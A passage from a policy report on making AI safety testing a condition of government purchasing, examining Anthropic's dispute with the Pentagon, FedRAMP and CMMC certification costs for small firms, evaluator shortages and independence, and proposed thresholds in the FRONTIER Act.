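The clearest step with a known date that Google and xAI took was joining CAISI's testing agreements, which the government announced on 5 May, just over two months after the ban. Those agreements don't settle what the military may do with the models. In June, OpenAI also promised the government early access to its most capable models under the new executive order. Tillipman thinks procurement is partly why developers welcomed the order, since they all want more government business and had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it defied the government.

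Anthropic's response to the order complicates this explanation. The company praised the order and had let the government test its models since 2024, but it refused to allow the government unrestricted use of them. Its decisions clearly depended on what the buyer asked for as well as on how much it needed the buyer.

Several other explanations could account for Anthropic's refusal:

- *Company values.* Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders created it. Amodei also says that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, it had already made a larger sacrifice than the Pentagon contract without a buyer forcing it to.
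- *Reputation.* Anthropic presents itself as a company that puts safety first. Giving way publicly might have cost it customers and staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity, which suggests that some of the engineers these companies compete to hire cared about the outcome.
- *Politics.* Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A developer on better terms with the administration might have received more time or a compromise.
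- *Technical judgement.* Anthropic said its training and testing had shown that Claude was not safe for the two uses. A rival with a different model, or more confidence in the law, could honestly have disagreed.

One refusal is consistent with all of these explanations, so the case cannot establish that low dependence causes developers to refuse. To test that, a researcher would need to compare many developers that received the same demand but depended on the buyer to different degrees.

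### What the case means for buyers and developers

The Pentagon used its buying power to remove a developer's restrictions, while the benefits agency in the invented tender would use the same kind of power to obtain a test. Under the theory of dependence, a powerful buyer need not favour safety. GSA's draft ban on refusals would also have removed restrictions. According to Tillipman, a presidential memorandum in June also directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

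A buyer's insistence on all lawful uses can also conflict with safety testing. If a developer's tests show that a model is unreliable for a certain use, the obvious precaution is to forbid that use until the model improves. Such a buyer may still want the test results, but the developer can no longer respond to them by restricting use. The September ruling makes this harder because it allows the Pentagon to treat a developer's limits as a supply-chain risk even when the developer means no harm.

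The case also shows that contract revenue alone understates dependence, because it leaves out the contractors among Anthropic's customers. The government also has power over developers as a regulator. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Although the restrictions were not a purchase condition, a developer deciding whether to refuse a government buyer has reason to consider the government's regulatory power too.

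Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and wait for the results. A small developer with the same restrictions might sell half its output to defence contractors and have only two months of cash. Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after it sued, but the appeals court took more than six months to rule on the other designation. The small developer could run out of money before a court heard its case, even if that case were stronger than Anthropic's.

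## Have earlier supplier certification schemes favoured large firms?

Earlier US certification schemes have probably cost small suppliers a larger share of their sales than they have cost large ones. There is little evidence that the schemes drove many small firms out of the market or made it more concentrated.

FedRAMP and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) are the closest precedents for making AI tests a condition of purchase. FedRAMP authorises cloud services (software and computing that customers use over the internet) for federal agencies. CMMC checks how defence contractors protect sensitive information. According to Tillipman, both grew out of government policies that later became practical or contractual requirements for suppliers. Both deal with ordinary cybersecurity, so neither assesses whether an AI model has dangerous abilities.

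### Three outcomes to keep apart

People who say that a scheme "favours large firms" may mean any of three things:

- *Higher relative cost.* Small firms spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance, which the ratio F/R measures.
- *Exit.* Small firms stop selling to the buyer, or never start.
- *Concentration.* A few firms end up with a larger share of sales.

Small firms may stay in a market even when certification costs them relatively more, because a contract may be worth the expense. If some do leave, the market does not necessarily become more concentrated. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of all firms' market shares. The next table applies it to an invented market with one large firm and ten small ones.

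| Situation | Market shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | One firm with 50%, ten with 5% each | 2,750 |
| Two small firms leave and the other small firms take their sales | One firm with 50%, eight with 6.25% each | 2,813 |
| Nobody leaves, but the large firm takes a fifth of the small firms' sales | One firm with 60%, ten with 4% each | 3,760 |

The loss of two firms barely changes the index, while the large firm's gain raises it by more than a third without anyone leaving.

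### How FedRAMP works and who pays

For most of FedRAMP's history, a cloud provider usually needed a federal agency to sponsor it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes this route:

1. The provider can pay an independent assessor to check whether its service is ready for the process.
2. It finds an agency that wants the service and will sponsor it.
3. The assessor tests the service's security and reports the results. The provider plans how to fix any weaknesses.
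4. The agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the service.
5. The FedRAMP office reviews the assessment and lists the service as authorised, so that other agencies can reuse the work.

The provider pays the assessor and covers any changes to its service, while the agency pays for its own review. Eight providers gave GAO cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Much of this variation arose because they counted different expenses. One provider reported about $367,000 for the assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million, including staff, contractors and infrastructure changes.

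A $3 million bill would be 30% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million, but 0.03% for one with sales of $10 billion. Small firms therefore very likely face higher costs relative to their revenue, though GAO's figures cannot show how much higher these usually are. FedRAMP says Congress had asked GAO to assess the particular burdens on small firms, but GAO's sample included only three small businesses and was not designed to represent all providers. Better data may not be available soon, because FedRAMP has decided not to collect or publish assessors' prices in its online marketplace.

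A supplier that can afford the test can still be kept out if the buyer lacks the spare resources to authorise its service. Four providers, two of them small, told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor. Some agencies wanted a service but would not take on the cost of authorising it. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that each authorisation cost it about $380,000.

A provider that found a sponsor could still expect to wait two to three years for full authorisation, as FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged in a review of its own problems. If a small firm spent $100,000 a month to keep its government sales team while it waited, the delay would cost it $2.4 million to $3.6 million.

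### Did small cloud firms leave?

About 10% of the almost 300 companies with FedRAMP certification were small businesses in March 2023, according to the programme's acting director in Route Fifty's *FedRAMP, StateRAMP cultivate small biz providers* (2023). Five years earlier, FedRAMP (2018) put the share at over 30%. The two figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one may include firms that were still going through the process. Neither figure shows how many small firms wanted to sell cloud services to the government and gave up.

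Sales figures show no sign of a mass exit by small firms. Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* found that identifiable federal cloud spending with small businesses rose by $200 million, or about 5%, to $4.4 billion in the 2025 financial year. Their share may still have fallen if total spending rose faster. The $4.4 billion could also include sales by small firms that resell or install a large company's certified service.

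A certificate can help a small firm, but some small firms may be unable to afford one. In its *Annual Report to Congress and the General Services Administration (GSA) Administrator* (2024), FSCAC, a federal advisory committee on cloud security, said that small businesses benefited from FedRAMP mainly through reuse and repeat sales. An unknown company that has passed a recognised assessment can show the same evidence to every agency. However, one committee member called the "incredible cost" a barrier to entry.

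Some small firms get round the cost by running their software on a platform that already has authorisation. They inherit many of the platform's security measures instead of building their own. IT Brew's *Meet the startup helping businesses get FedRAMP certified* reports that Knox Systems, a start-up that offers such a platform, has helped more than 50 companies get certified since May 2025. Palantir, Cisco and IBM offer similar services.

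This is good evidence that a certification rule need not exclude small firms, but they become dependent on the platforms that give them access to federal customers. A small firm may find it hard to leave its platform even if the price rises. The number of small sellers could therefore grow while the platform market becomes more concentrated.

### What FedRAMP 20x changed

FedRAMP announced a faster process called 20x in 2025 and opened it to all providers in June 2026. Providers show that they meet measurable security goals, partly through automated checks, whereas the old process relied on long written descriptions. They also no longer need an agency sponsor (GSA, *AI in Action*, 2025). Slack resources alone could not secure a sponsor under the old process.

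The new rules sort services into four classes, A to D, with stricter requirements at each step. FedRAMP (2026) says providers can increase their investment as agencies' interest grows. A small firm could start with Class A and put off the larger expense until it had customers.

FedRAMP granted an average of fewer than 50 authorisations a year in the five years before the reform (FedRAMP, 2025) and 144 in the 2025 financial year. But 131 of those came through the old process, after the office assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog. By November 2026, only 37 of the 557 certified services FedRAMP listed had used 20x. It is too early to judge whether 20x has raised small firms' share.

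Certain AI services received priority. Under rules that FedRAMP (2025) published in August 2025, a provider qualified if its service met five conditions:

- It was a conversational AI service with business features such as single sign-on.
- It kept customers' data separate and protected.
- At least five major agencies wanted it, or the government's council of chief information officers recommended it.
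- Agencies could buy it through GSA's standard supplier contract.
- It could meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The 40-person developer in the invented tender would fail the third condition, because only one agency wants its assistant. The first service on the priority list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Priority services got extra help before and after the assessment. They also had access to the second pilot, which FedRAMP (2026) says was open only to priority AI services, providers that had passed the first pilot, and certain security tools. A developer that already had customers across government therefore had a head start in getting the certificate, which would bring it more government customers.

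FedRAMP had a sensible reason for this order, since a service wanted by five agencies will help more federal staff than a service wanted by one. The largest developers were also not always certified first. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certificate, the level closest to the old standard for most services. OpenAI had a pilot certificate at that level, Google had one at a lower level, and Anthropic was still in the process.

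Buyers can also reduce the need for suppliers to pay for certification before winning a contract. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a cloud supplier did not need an existing FedRAMP certificate to win, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026).

### CMMC's levels and costs

CMMC has three levels, which depend on the information a contractor handles:

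- *Level 1* covers basic contract information that the government does not intend to publish. The contractor assesses itself every year.
- *Level 2* covers sensitive but unclassified information, such as some technical drawings. The contractor has to meet 110 security requirements. Depending on the contract, it assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor every three years.
- *Level 3* adds further requirements for programmes that face the most capable attackers, and government assessors check them.

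In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment and the yearly confirmations that follow it would cost about $105,000 for a small firm and $118,000 for a larger one. As a share of revenue, the cost would be about 890 times as high for a small firm with $10 million in revenue as for a larger firm with $10 billion.

Those estimates left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, on the reasoning that contractors already had to meet them. The Small Business Administration's estimates, as reported in MeriTalk's *Study* (2026), are much higher: $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The two agencies' figures probably differ because they counted different costs.

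In a survey covered by the same article, 302 defence contractors reported spending an average of $155,204 a year on cybersecurity. That comes to about $466,000 over the three years a certificate lasts, so the survey need not contradict the higher estimates. It also covers large firms and spending unrelated to CMMC.

Assessors are another constraint. The Pentagon expected about 77,000 firms to need an outside Level 2 assessment, or roughly 25,700 a year once the three-year cycle is running. If each assessment company handled 50 a year (an invented figure), the scheme would need more than 500 of them. *Half the defense base still builds security around compliance* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a poll in which complaints about inconsistent assessors were almost as common as complaints about cost. An unexpected demand from an assessor is hardest on a firm that has already spent its whole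 budget preparing.

### Did small defence contractors leave?

In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II of its CMMC cybersecurity certification scheme, which would have required outside assessments in many more contracts from November. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) links the decision to concerns about the burden on small contractors. The suspension shows that officials took seriously the risk that small firms would leave, but they acted before most of the requirement took effect, so it does not prove that small firms had left.

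There is little direct evidence that certification has driven smaller firms out of defence work. Cascade Business News' *Margarita Howard, HX5, and the Intersection of CMMC and DoD Acquisition Reform* claims that some smaller contractors have decided the work is no longer worth the cost, but it gives no numbers and is largely a profile of one contractor. It also quotes the Small Business Administration's advocacy office, which predicted that many small firms would be "dissuaded from even attempting" certification.

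In the Help Net Security poll, 51% of respondents called the cost of preparation and assessment prohibitive, but they could say so and still comply. The organisers did not ask about firm size, and they polled people at a cybersecurity conference, where firms that had already given up on defence contracts would be unlikely to appear.

Contractors' behaviour after the suspension suggests they were not rushing to leave. MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance* describes a survey of 273 contractors in which 62% continued to install security measures as planned, and the same share discussed flow-down with their customers or suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes another survey in which most respondents had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Companies that sell compliance services ran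 these surveys, and they too reached only firms that were still contractors.

CMMC provides strong evidence that certification costs smaller firms relatively more, but weak evidence that it leads firms to leave the market. It provides no useful evidence on market concentration, because none of the surveys measured market shares.

If a scheme removes the outside check to help small firms, buyers cannot easily tell whether a high score reflects better security or more generous marking. Contractors' average self-reported security score rose from −12 in 2024 to 51 in 2026, out of a maximum of 110, while the share of contractors that were very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 94% to 65%.

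### Concentration after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on market concentration comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR is a law rather than a purchase condition, but it affected concentration through customers' choice of vendor. Websites buy services such as advertising and visitor statistics from outside technology vendors. A website could face penalties under the GDPR over how it shared visitors' personal data, so it had a reason to drop vendors it did not trust.

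Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. A rise of that size would take the index in the invented market above from 2,750 to about 3,220.

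Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained market share, and most of the increase in concentration was among vendors that used personal data. The law explains this pattern, and how suddenly it appeared, much better than a gradual change in technology or taste does.

Overall, vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018, roughly seven months later. The changes lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

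The study shows that concentration can rise simply because worried customers keep the suppliers they know. It does not show that compliance cost small vendors relatively more, because it did not compare what small and large vendors paid. It also does not show that vendors left the market, because a vendor that lost some websites could stay in business and win them back. An AI buyer that cannot judge a small developer's test results might also stay with a supplier it knows, and a certificate that buyers trust could make the small developer a less risky choice.

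### What AI testing shares with these schemes

AI safety testing has a similar cost problem to these earlier schemes. Much of the expense comes before the first sale, few outside testers are available, and large contractors pass requirements on to small suppliers. Frequent product changes also cause problems in both cases. A software trade association quoted by FedRAMP complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change could take 4 to 12 months. An AI developer might replace its model more than once in that time.

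But FedRAMP and CMMC have several features that make the burden easier to manage, and AI testing mostly lacks them:

| Feature | FedRAMP and CMMC | AI safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Public requirements, with notice of changes | No common standard, and a classified one for the US government's frontier cyber tests |
| Testers | Accredited assessors | No common accreditation |
| Reuse | Agencies can reuse a FedRAMP assessment, and a Level 2 certificate lasts three years | Each buyer decides whether to accept an earlier result |
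| Help from a larger supplier | A certified platform can meet many of the requirements | Tests of a base model may cover its dangerous abilities but not the finished product's safeguards |

The most important difference between AI safety testing and FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security scheme, is that AI safety testing has no common standard. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) describes its new rules as "one stable ruleset". According to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*, the rules become mandatory in January 2027, the last grace periods end in February 2028, and authorisations under the old process expire at the end of 2028. A small cloud firm can therefore plan its spending more than two years ahead.

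An AI developer usually cannot spread the cost of a safety test over several years. If the $150,000 test in the hypothetical tender stayed valid for three years, it would cost $50,000 a year. If new attacks or new abilities made it obsolete every six months, the developer would pay $300,000 a year, six times as much, and would have to prepare without knowing what the next test would cover. The GSA clause creates a similar difficulty by letting agencies use their own benchmarks.

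A public standard would not remove all the uncertainty. Even in the 20x pilot, assessors were unsure how deep their testing should go. For frontier models, Tillipman proposes publishing the method, accrediting outside testers and keeping only the sensitive threat details secret. Developers could then prepare for the assessment without seeing the exact questions.

A standard that never changed would cost small firms the least, but it would miss dangerous abilities that models gained after officials wrote it. Buyers could limit this problem by updating some tests more often than others. The benefits agency could use the same method for several years to test whether an assistant leaks claimants' records, adding new attacks on a published schedule. Tests for dangerous cyber abilities would need more frequent revision, but a small developer with an ordinary model might never have to take them.

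## Which market conditions concentrate safety testing in well-resourced developers?

Safety testing is likely to concentrate in well-resourced developers when each buyer insists on its own test, evaluators are scarce, suppliers have to pay in advance, large rivals sell below cost, or every developer has the same duties. Buyers and governments can change all these conditions. The evidence comes mostly from economic models, proposed laws and certification schemes in other industries, so it is better at explaining how each condition works than at showing how much each one matters.

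One developer can do all the safety testing even when several make sales. Suppose the benefits agency's tender gives 10 points out of 100 for test results, and only the frontier developer has any. Small developers could still win on price. If the agency made the test a minimum requirement, small developers without results would lose those sales too. Sales could also be concentrated while testing is widespread, for example if a public laboratory tested every product for free but most buyers still chose the same two suppliers.

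### Results that only one buyer accepts

Suppose three agencies each require their own $150,000 test. Selling to all three would cost a developer $450,000 in testing, which a 40-person company with $200,000 in free cash cannot afford. If the agencies accept each other's results, the company pays for one $150,000 test, or $50,000 per agency.

Mutual recognition also helps large developers, and saves them more per sale. Without it, a frontier developer and the small company would both pay $150,000 per agency. A frontier developer that sells to 100 agencies would pay $1,500 per agency for a shared test, about a thirtieth of what the small company would pay. Recognition therefore makes the test affordable for the small company but increases the large developer's relative advantage.

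FedRAMP's reusable assessments are the main precedent. Supporters of a federal AI law make a similar argument about state rules. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Peters backs uniform national standards over a "fifty-state patchwork". *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, also supports national rules, but warns that replacing many uncertain demands with one expensive bottleneck would leave new companies with less opportunity than the sponsors promise. For example, a single $600,000 audit would cost a small developer more than the three $150,000 tests it replaced.

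Recognition can also lower the quality of testing. If every agency has to accept every evaluator's results, developers will be tempted to choose the most lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Agencies could also agree on minimum testing requirements, such as how many attacks testers try and which version of the product they use. Each agency could then pay for a short extra test of anything specific to its own records.

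### A shortage of evaluators

When there are too few evaluators, some developers have to wait even if they can pay. Suppose the available evaluators can do 200 full evaluations a year and developers want 300. Large developers can reserve time a year ahead and offer an evaluator several models to test. A small developer that needs one test before a tender closes in six weeks is a less attractive client, so its evaluation is more likely to be among the 100 that don't get done.

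Amuse on X compares the problem to bridge inspections in a hypothetical country where only three firms may inspect and each appointment takes nine months. Few people would build bridges there, although no law forbids it. Brundage and colleagues also list the growth of the auditing industry among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing. They suggest that evaluators without all the necessary skills could subcontract some of the work or form a consortium.

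A licensing scheme could help buyers identify competent evaluators, but strict entry requirements would worsen the shortage. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several levels and specialties, which could let a small security firm qualify to test for data leaks without also having to assess biological risks. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, wants licensed evaluators to compete and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable.

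The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, includes such a scheme. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and Congress's audit office would study the market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year. These studies could reveal a shortage of evaluators, but fixing it would still require training more.

Governments can also test models, as CAISI does for some frontier models. Congressman Josh Gottheimer does not think outside audits are sufficient by themselves, and would require the government to review the most powerful models. Government testing can remove the evaluator's fee, but government laboratories also have limited staff and will usually test the most dangerous models first. For ordinary products, buyers could share the cost. If six agencies split the $150,000 test of the benefits assistant, each would pay $25,000.

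### Access and independence

Even when evaluators are scarce, they have little power over a frontier developer, because the developer controls access to its model. An evaluator that wants to study the most advanced systems may accept a short test or a narrow set of questions so that the developer invites it back. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should set their own measures and criteria instead of checking ones the company has chosen. The company could correct factual errors but would have no say over the conclusions.

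They also propose legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practices. This could particularly help small developers, because outsiders might find faults in their products without a contract or a fee. But these volunteers choose what to test, and may never look at the product a buyer wants.

Developers pay for most private testing. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. It has $2.5 million at stake when it decides how to word a critical report. Even if the contract states that payment does not depend on the result, the developer can still choose not to hire the evaluator again.

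Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Many of them work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But their warning about who pays for audits is more credible because it applies to their own organisations.

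The buyer could pay instead, but an agency eager to start using a product may also prefer a good result. Alternatively, all developers could contribute to a fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators. If contributions rose with revenue, large developers would pay for part of small developers' testing. The administrator would need some protection from the fund's largest contributors.

In autumn 2026, some frontier developers began to plan for embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside the developer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for them in September. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Anthropic committed to them on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for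 legislation that Amodei published on 30 November. Another is mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license.

Embedding evaluators with the developer's staff could largely solve the problem of access. They could examine a model while it was still in training and ask questions when a result looked odd. But they would also rely on those colleagues for information every day, and might hope to work for the company later.

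Hot Air, in a polemic against Anthropic, alleges that many likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to the company's leaders, founders or investors. The article treats almost the whole field of AI safety as Anthropic's creation, but some ties are likely in a field with so few specialists. If evaluators had to disclose their ties, a buyer could judge each case separately.

Embedded evaluators suit large developers much better than small ones. Five evaluators would hardly be noticeable in a company with several thousand employees, but would equal an eighth of the staff at a 40-person company. If frontier developers hired many of the available experts full-time, small developers would find it harder to hire one for a few weeks. Several small companies could share a visiting evaluator, provided each trusted that person to keep its secrets from the others.

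### Tests the supplier has to pay for

When the supplier pays for a test, the cost can decide who wins the contract. Suppose the small developer and the frontier developer would each spend $500,000, excluding testing, to supply the benefits agency. The frontier developer already has suitable test results and bids $500,000. The small developer has to recover the cost of its test, so it bids $650,000 and loses on price.

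The agency could pay for the test under a separate line in the contract and leave that line out of the price comparison. Both developers would then bid $500,000 and compete on their products. If the agency chose the small developer, it would pay $650,000 in total. The extra $150,000 might be worth paying for a better product, or to keep a competitor in the market for the next tender. It would be hard to justify if the products were equally good and plenty of other suppliers remained.

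A refund would not help a developer that cannot pay the bill upfront. The agency could instead pay the evaluator directly, which would also make the evaluator less dependent on the developer. The agency would need to cap the price, since a developer that does not pay for a test has little reason to look for a cheaper one.

### Who pays for safety when many companies share a model?

It is harder to settle who pays for testing when the supplier builds its product on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one model provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

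The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more data for safety training.
2. Each customer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each customer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The customers compete with one another by deciding how much to produce.

Tsoy works backwards from the last step, because each company takes the later steps into account when it makes a decision. A customer's cost for each unit it produces is:

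*c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *n* is the provider's safety investment and *k* is the customer's. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The letter *a* stands for the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* for the extra cost of accidents that better training could prevent, and *β* for how quickly more data prevents them.

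Each customer has a level of safety above which further investment costs more than it saves, and the customer adds just enough to the provider's contribution to reach that level. Suppose the level is 100 units. If the provider raises its contribution from 60 to 80, the customer cuts its own from 40 to 20, so the customer spends less but the product is no safer. The provider makes the product safer only if it contributes more than 100.

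### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it could spend $1 million on work that would save ten customers $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the provider can bargain for 40% of this saving, it earns $800,000 in extra fees and loses $200,000 overall. It therefore does not do the work, although the provider and its customers together would have gained $1 million.

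The customers could solve the problem by contributing $150,000 each, which would give the provider a $500,000 profit and still save each customer $50,000. But in Tsoy's model each customer bargains separately, and only after the provider has decided how much to invest, so no customer has a reason to pay in advance for work that also helps its rivals.

The provider also invests more if customers pay a flat subscription than if they pay per token. Per-token fees raise a customer's running costs and make it less competitive, so the provider gains less from the same saving.

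Competition, by contrast, usually leads the customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take sales from the others. The combined effect can be too much or too little investment, which is why Tsoy says only that the provider "may" invest too little. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety investment if it leaves the customers with too little profit to fund it.

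### Why a strict minimum may drive the provider out

In Tsoy's model, a government requirement that the provider reach a minimum level of safety never lowers total safety investment, as long as the companies stay in the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one customer, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its omission of competition and bargaining.

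But the provider's profit falls if the minimum is higher than the level it would have chosen. Suppose it earns $5 million a year in fees after running costs and spends $1 million on safety, for a profit of $4 million. A new rule forces it to spend $6 million on safety. Its customers have fewer accidents, so it can charge them another $500,000, but it still loses $500,000 a year and would do better to leave the market. A strict minimum for the finished products could similarly lead customers to stop using AI.

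Subsidies avoid this problem because they raise both safety investment and profits, but the government has to fund them. If customers add their own safety training, subsidising those customers makes the products safer; otherwise, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

In an extension of the model, Tsoy divides responsibility for accidents between the provider and its customers. Changing the split does not change safety investment if the total stays the same, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. This suggests that moving a duty from one company to another in a contract may affect prices more than safety. However, the result depends on both companies being able to pay. Tsoy's companies never run out of cash, so the model cannot show how slack affects their decisions.

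Other limits matter for applying the model to purchase conditions:

- *Company size.* The customers are identical in the main model, so it cannot show whether small ones would leave before large ones.
- *Type of risk.* Tsoy covers everyday errors that become less common with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks.
- *Enforcement.* Audits work perfectly and fines are high enough to deter cheating, so no company fakes its compliance.
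- *Disruption.* No customer gains enough from AI to drive its competitors out of business.

The model is also about making products safer, whereas a buyer's test produces evidence about how safe they are. Testing has a similar problem, though. One good test of a base model could benefit hundreds of companies that build on it, but the provider has too little reason to pay for that test if it cannot charge those companies.

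According to Tsoy, as long as customers find it costly to switch, adding more providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment and the main results unchanged. If a new provider might enter the market, however, the existing one can make a profit only if it has enough customers, which would mean at least three with subscription fees and 40% of the bargaining power. A provider with only a few customers may therefore be unable to recover the cost of safety work that a larger one could easily afford.

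### AI for a dollar

Small developers may also have to compete with products that are almost free. GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices for the whole federal government. Under agreements announced in 2025, large developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their AI assistants for about a dollar or less per agency for an introductory period.

No company can recover the cost of a $150,000 test from a price of $1. A large developer can pay for the test out of its other income and hope to win full-price contracts later, but a small one cannot wait that long. A small developer would struggle to compete with a $1 product even if testing were free, so $1 offers could concentrate sales whether or not the agency asks for tests. A test requirement adds to its disadvantage, and the companies that sell below cost may end up doing most of the testing.

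A price of $1 also reduces the buyer's influence, because the agency cannot put much pressure on a developer by threatening to withhold payment. A threat not to renew at the full price becomes less convincing as the agency's staff come to rely on the product.

Before accepting such an offer, the agency could compare prices over several years. If the large developer charges $1 in the first year and $400,000 in each of the next two, it costs $800,001 over three years. If the small developer charges $250,000 every year, it costs $750,000. The agency can make this comparison only if bidders have to commit to their later prices.

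Low prices alone do not prove that small developers have lost federal sales. An agency might use the $1 assistant for general office work and still pay for a specialised product that checks benefit claims.

### Sacks's objection to a low threshold

The last condition is a rule that gives every developer the same duties. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposal that would apply safety rules to models trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said this was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for the leading models. The rules would therefore reach smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could absorb the cost more easily.

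An audit at a fixed price adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger training run. As a rough estimate, if one AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A $1 million audit would add about 7% to that cost. Training with 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion, and the same audit would add about 0.07%.

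These figures support Sacks's point about relative cost, though a company that can spend $14 million training a model is much better funded than the 40-person developer. His objection also depends on whether the rules require an annual audit or only a short report on existing tests. EconoTimes does not report any estimate from Sacks of compliance costs.

A fixed threshold also applies to smaller companies over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, training at 10^25 operations would cost less than $2 million after six years. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep exempting the same kind of company, and would first need to check that the models below it had not become dangerous.

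### How the FRONTIER Act divides developers

Supporters of regulation reply that a law can give small firms lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act does this with thresholds for revenue, spending and computing. The bill concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models, according to its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

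Under the bill, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold Sacks criticised. The legislative summary site PolicyRisk gives the limits for large developers, and Amuse on X gives those for very large ones:

| Category | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI development spending in the past 36 months | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual independent audit of whether the developer follows its own published safety framework |
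| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation of whether the framework is good enough |

A developer has to exceed both limits, and its affiliates' revenue and spending count too. The 40-person company would be far below every threshold.

The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 summarises as foreseeable and material risks of harm such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage. It would therefore not usually cover a test of whether an assistant leaks claimants' records.

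Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reports that the June draft applied to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required licensed organisations to audit all of them. The draft would not have covered a developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years. The July bill would require that developer to have an annual audit, but not to have a licensed organisation judge its framework.

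The bill is not law. It went to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Even with these limits, the bill could affect small developers indirectly. Very large developers would need continuing assessments, which could increase demand for the evaluators that small developers also want to hire. Buyers might also copy the requirements into contracts with suppliers of every size. An agency could avoid this by asking only developers of frontier models for evidence about dangerous abilities, and asking every supplier that handles private records for a privacy test.

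A developer's size is an imperfect guide to risk. Under the same assumptions as before, a developer could train a model with just over 10^26 operations for about $140 million. If it had spent little else on AI, it would be well below the $1 billion limit and would not need the annual audit, although its model might be as dangerous as a large company's. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover this case, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether it met the threshold.

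### Lighter rules can help newcomers sell without making them test

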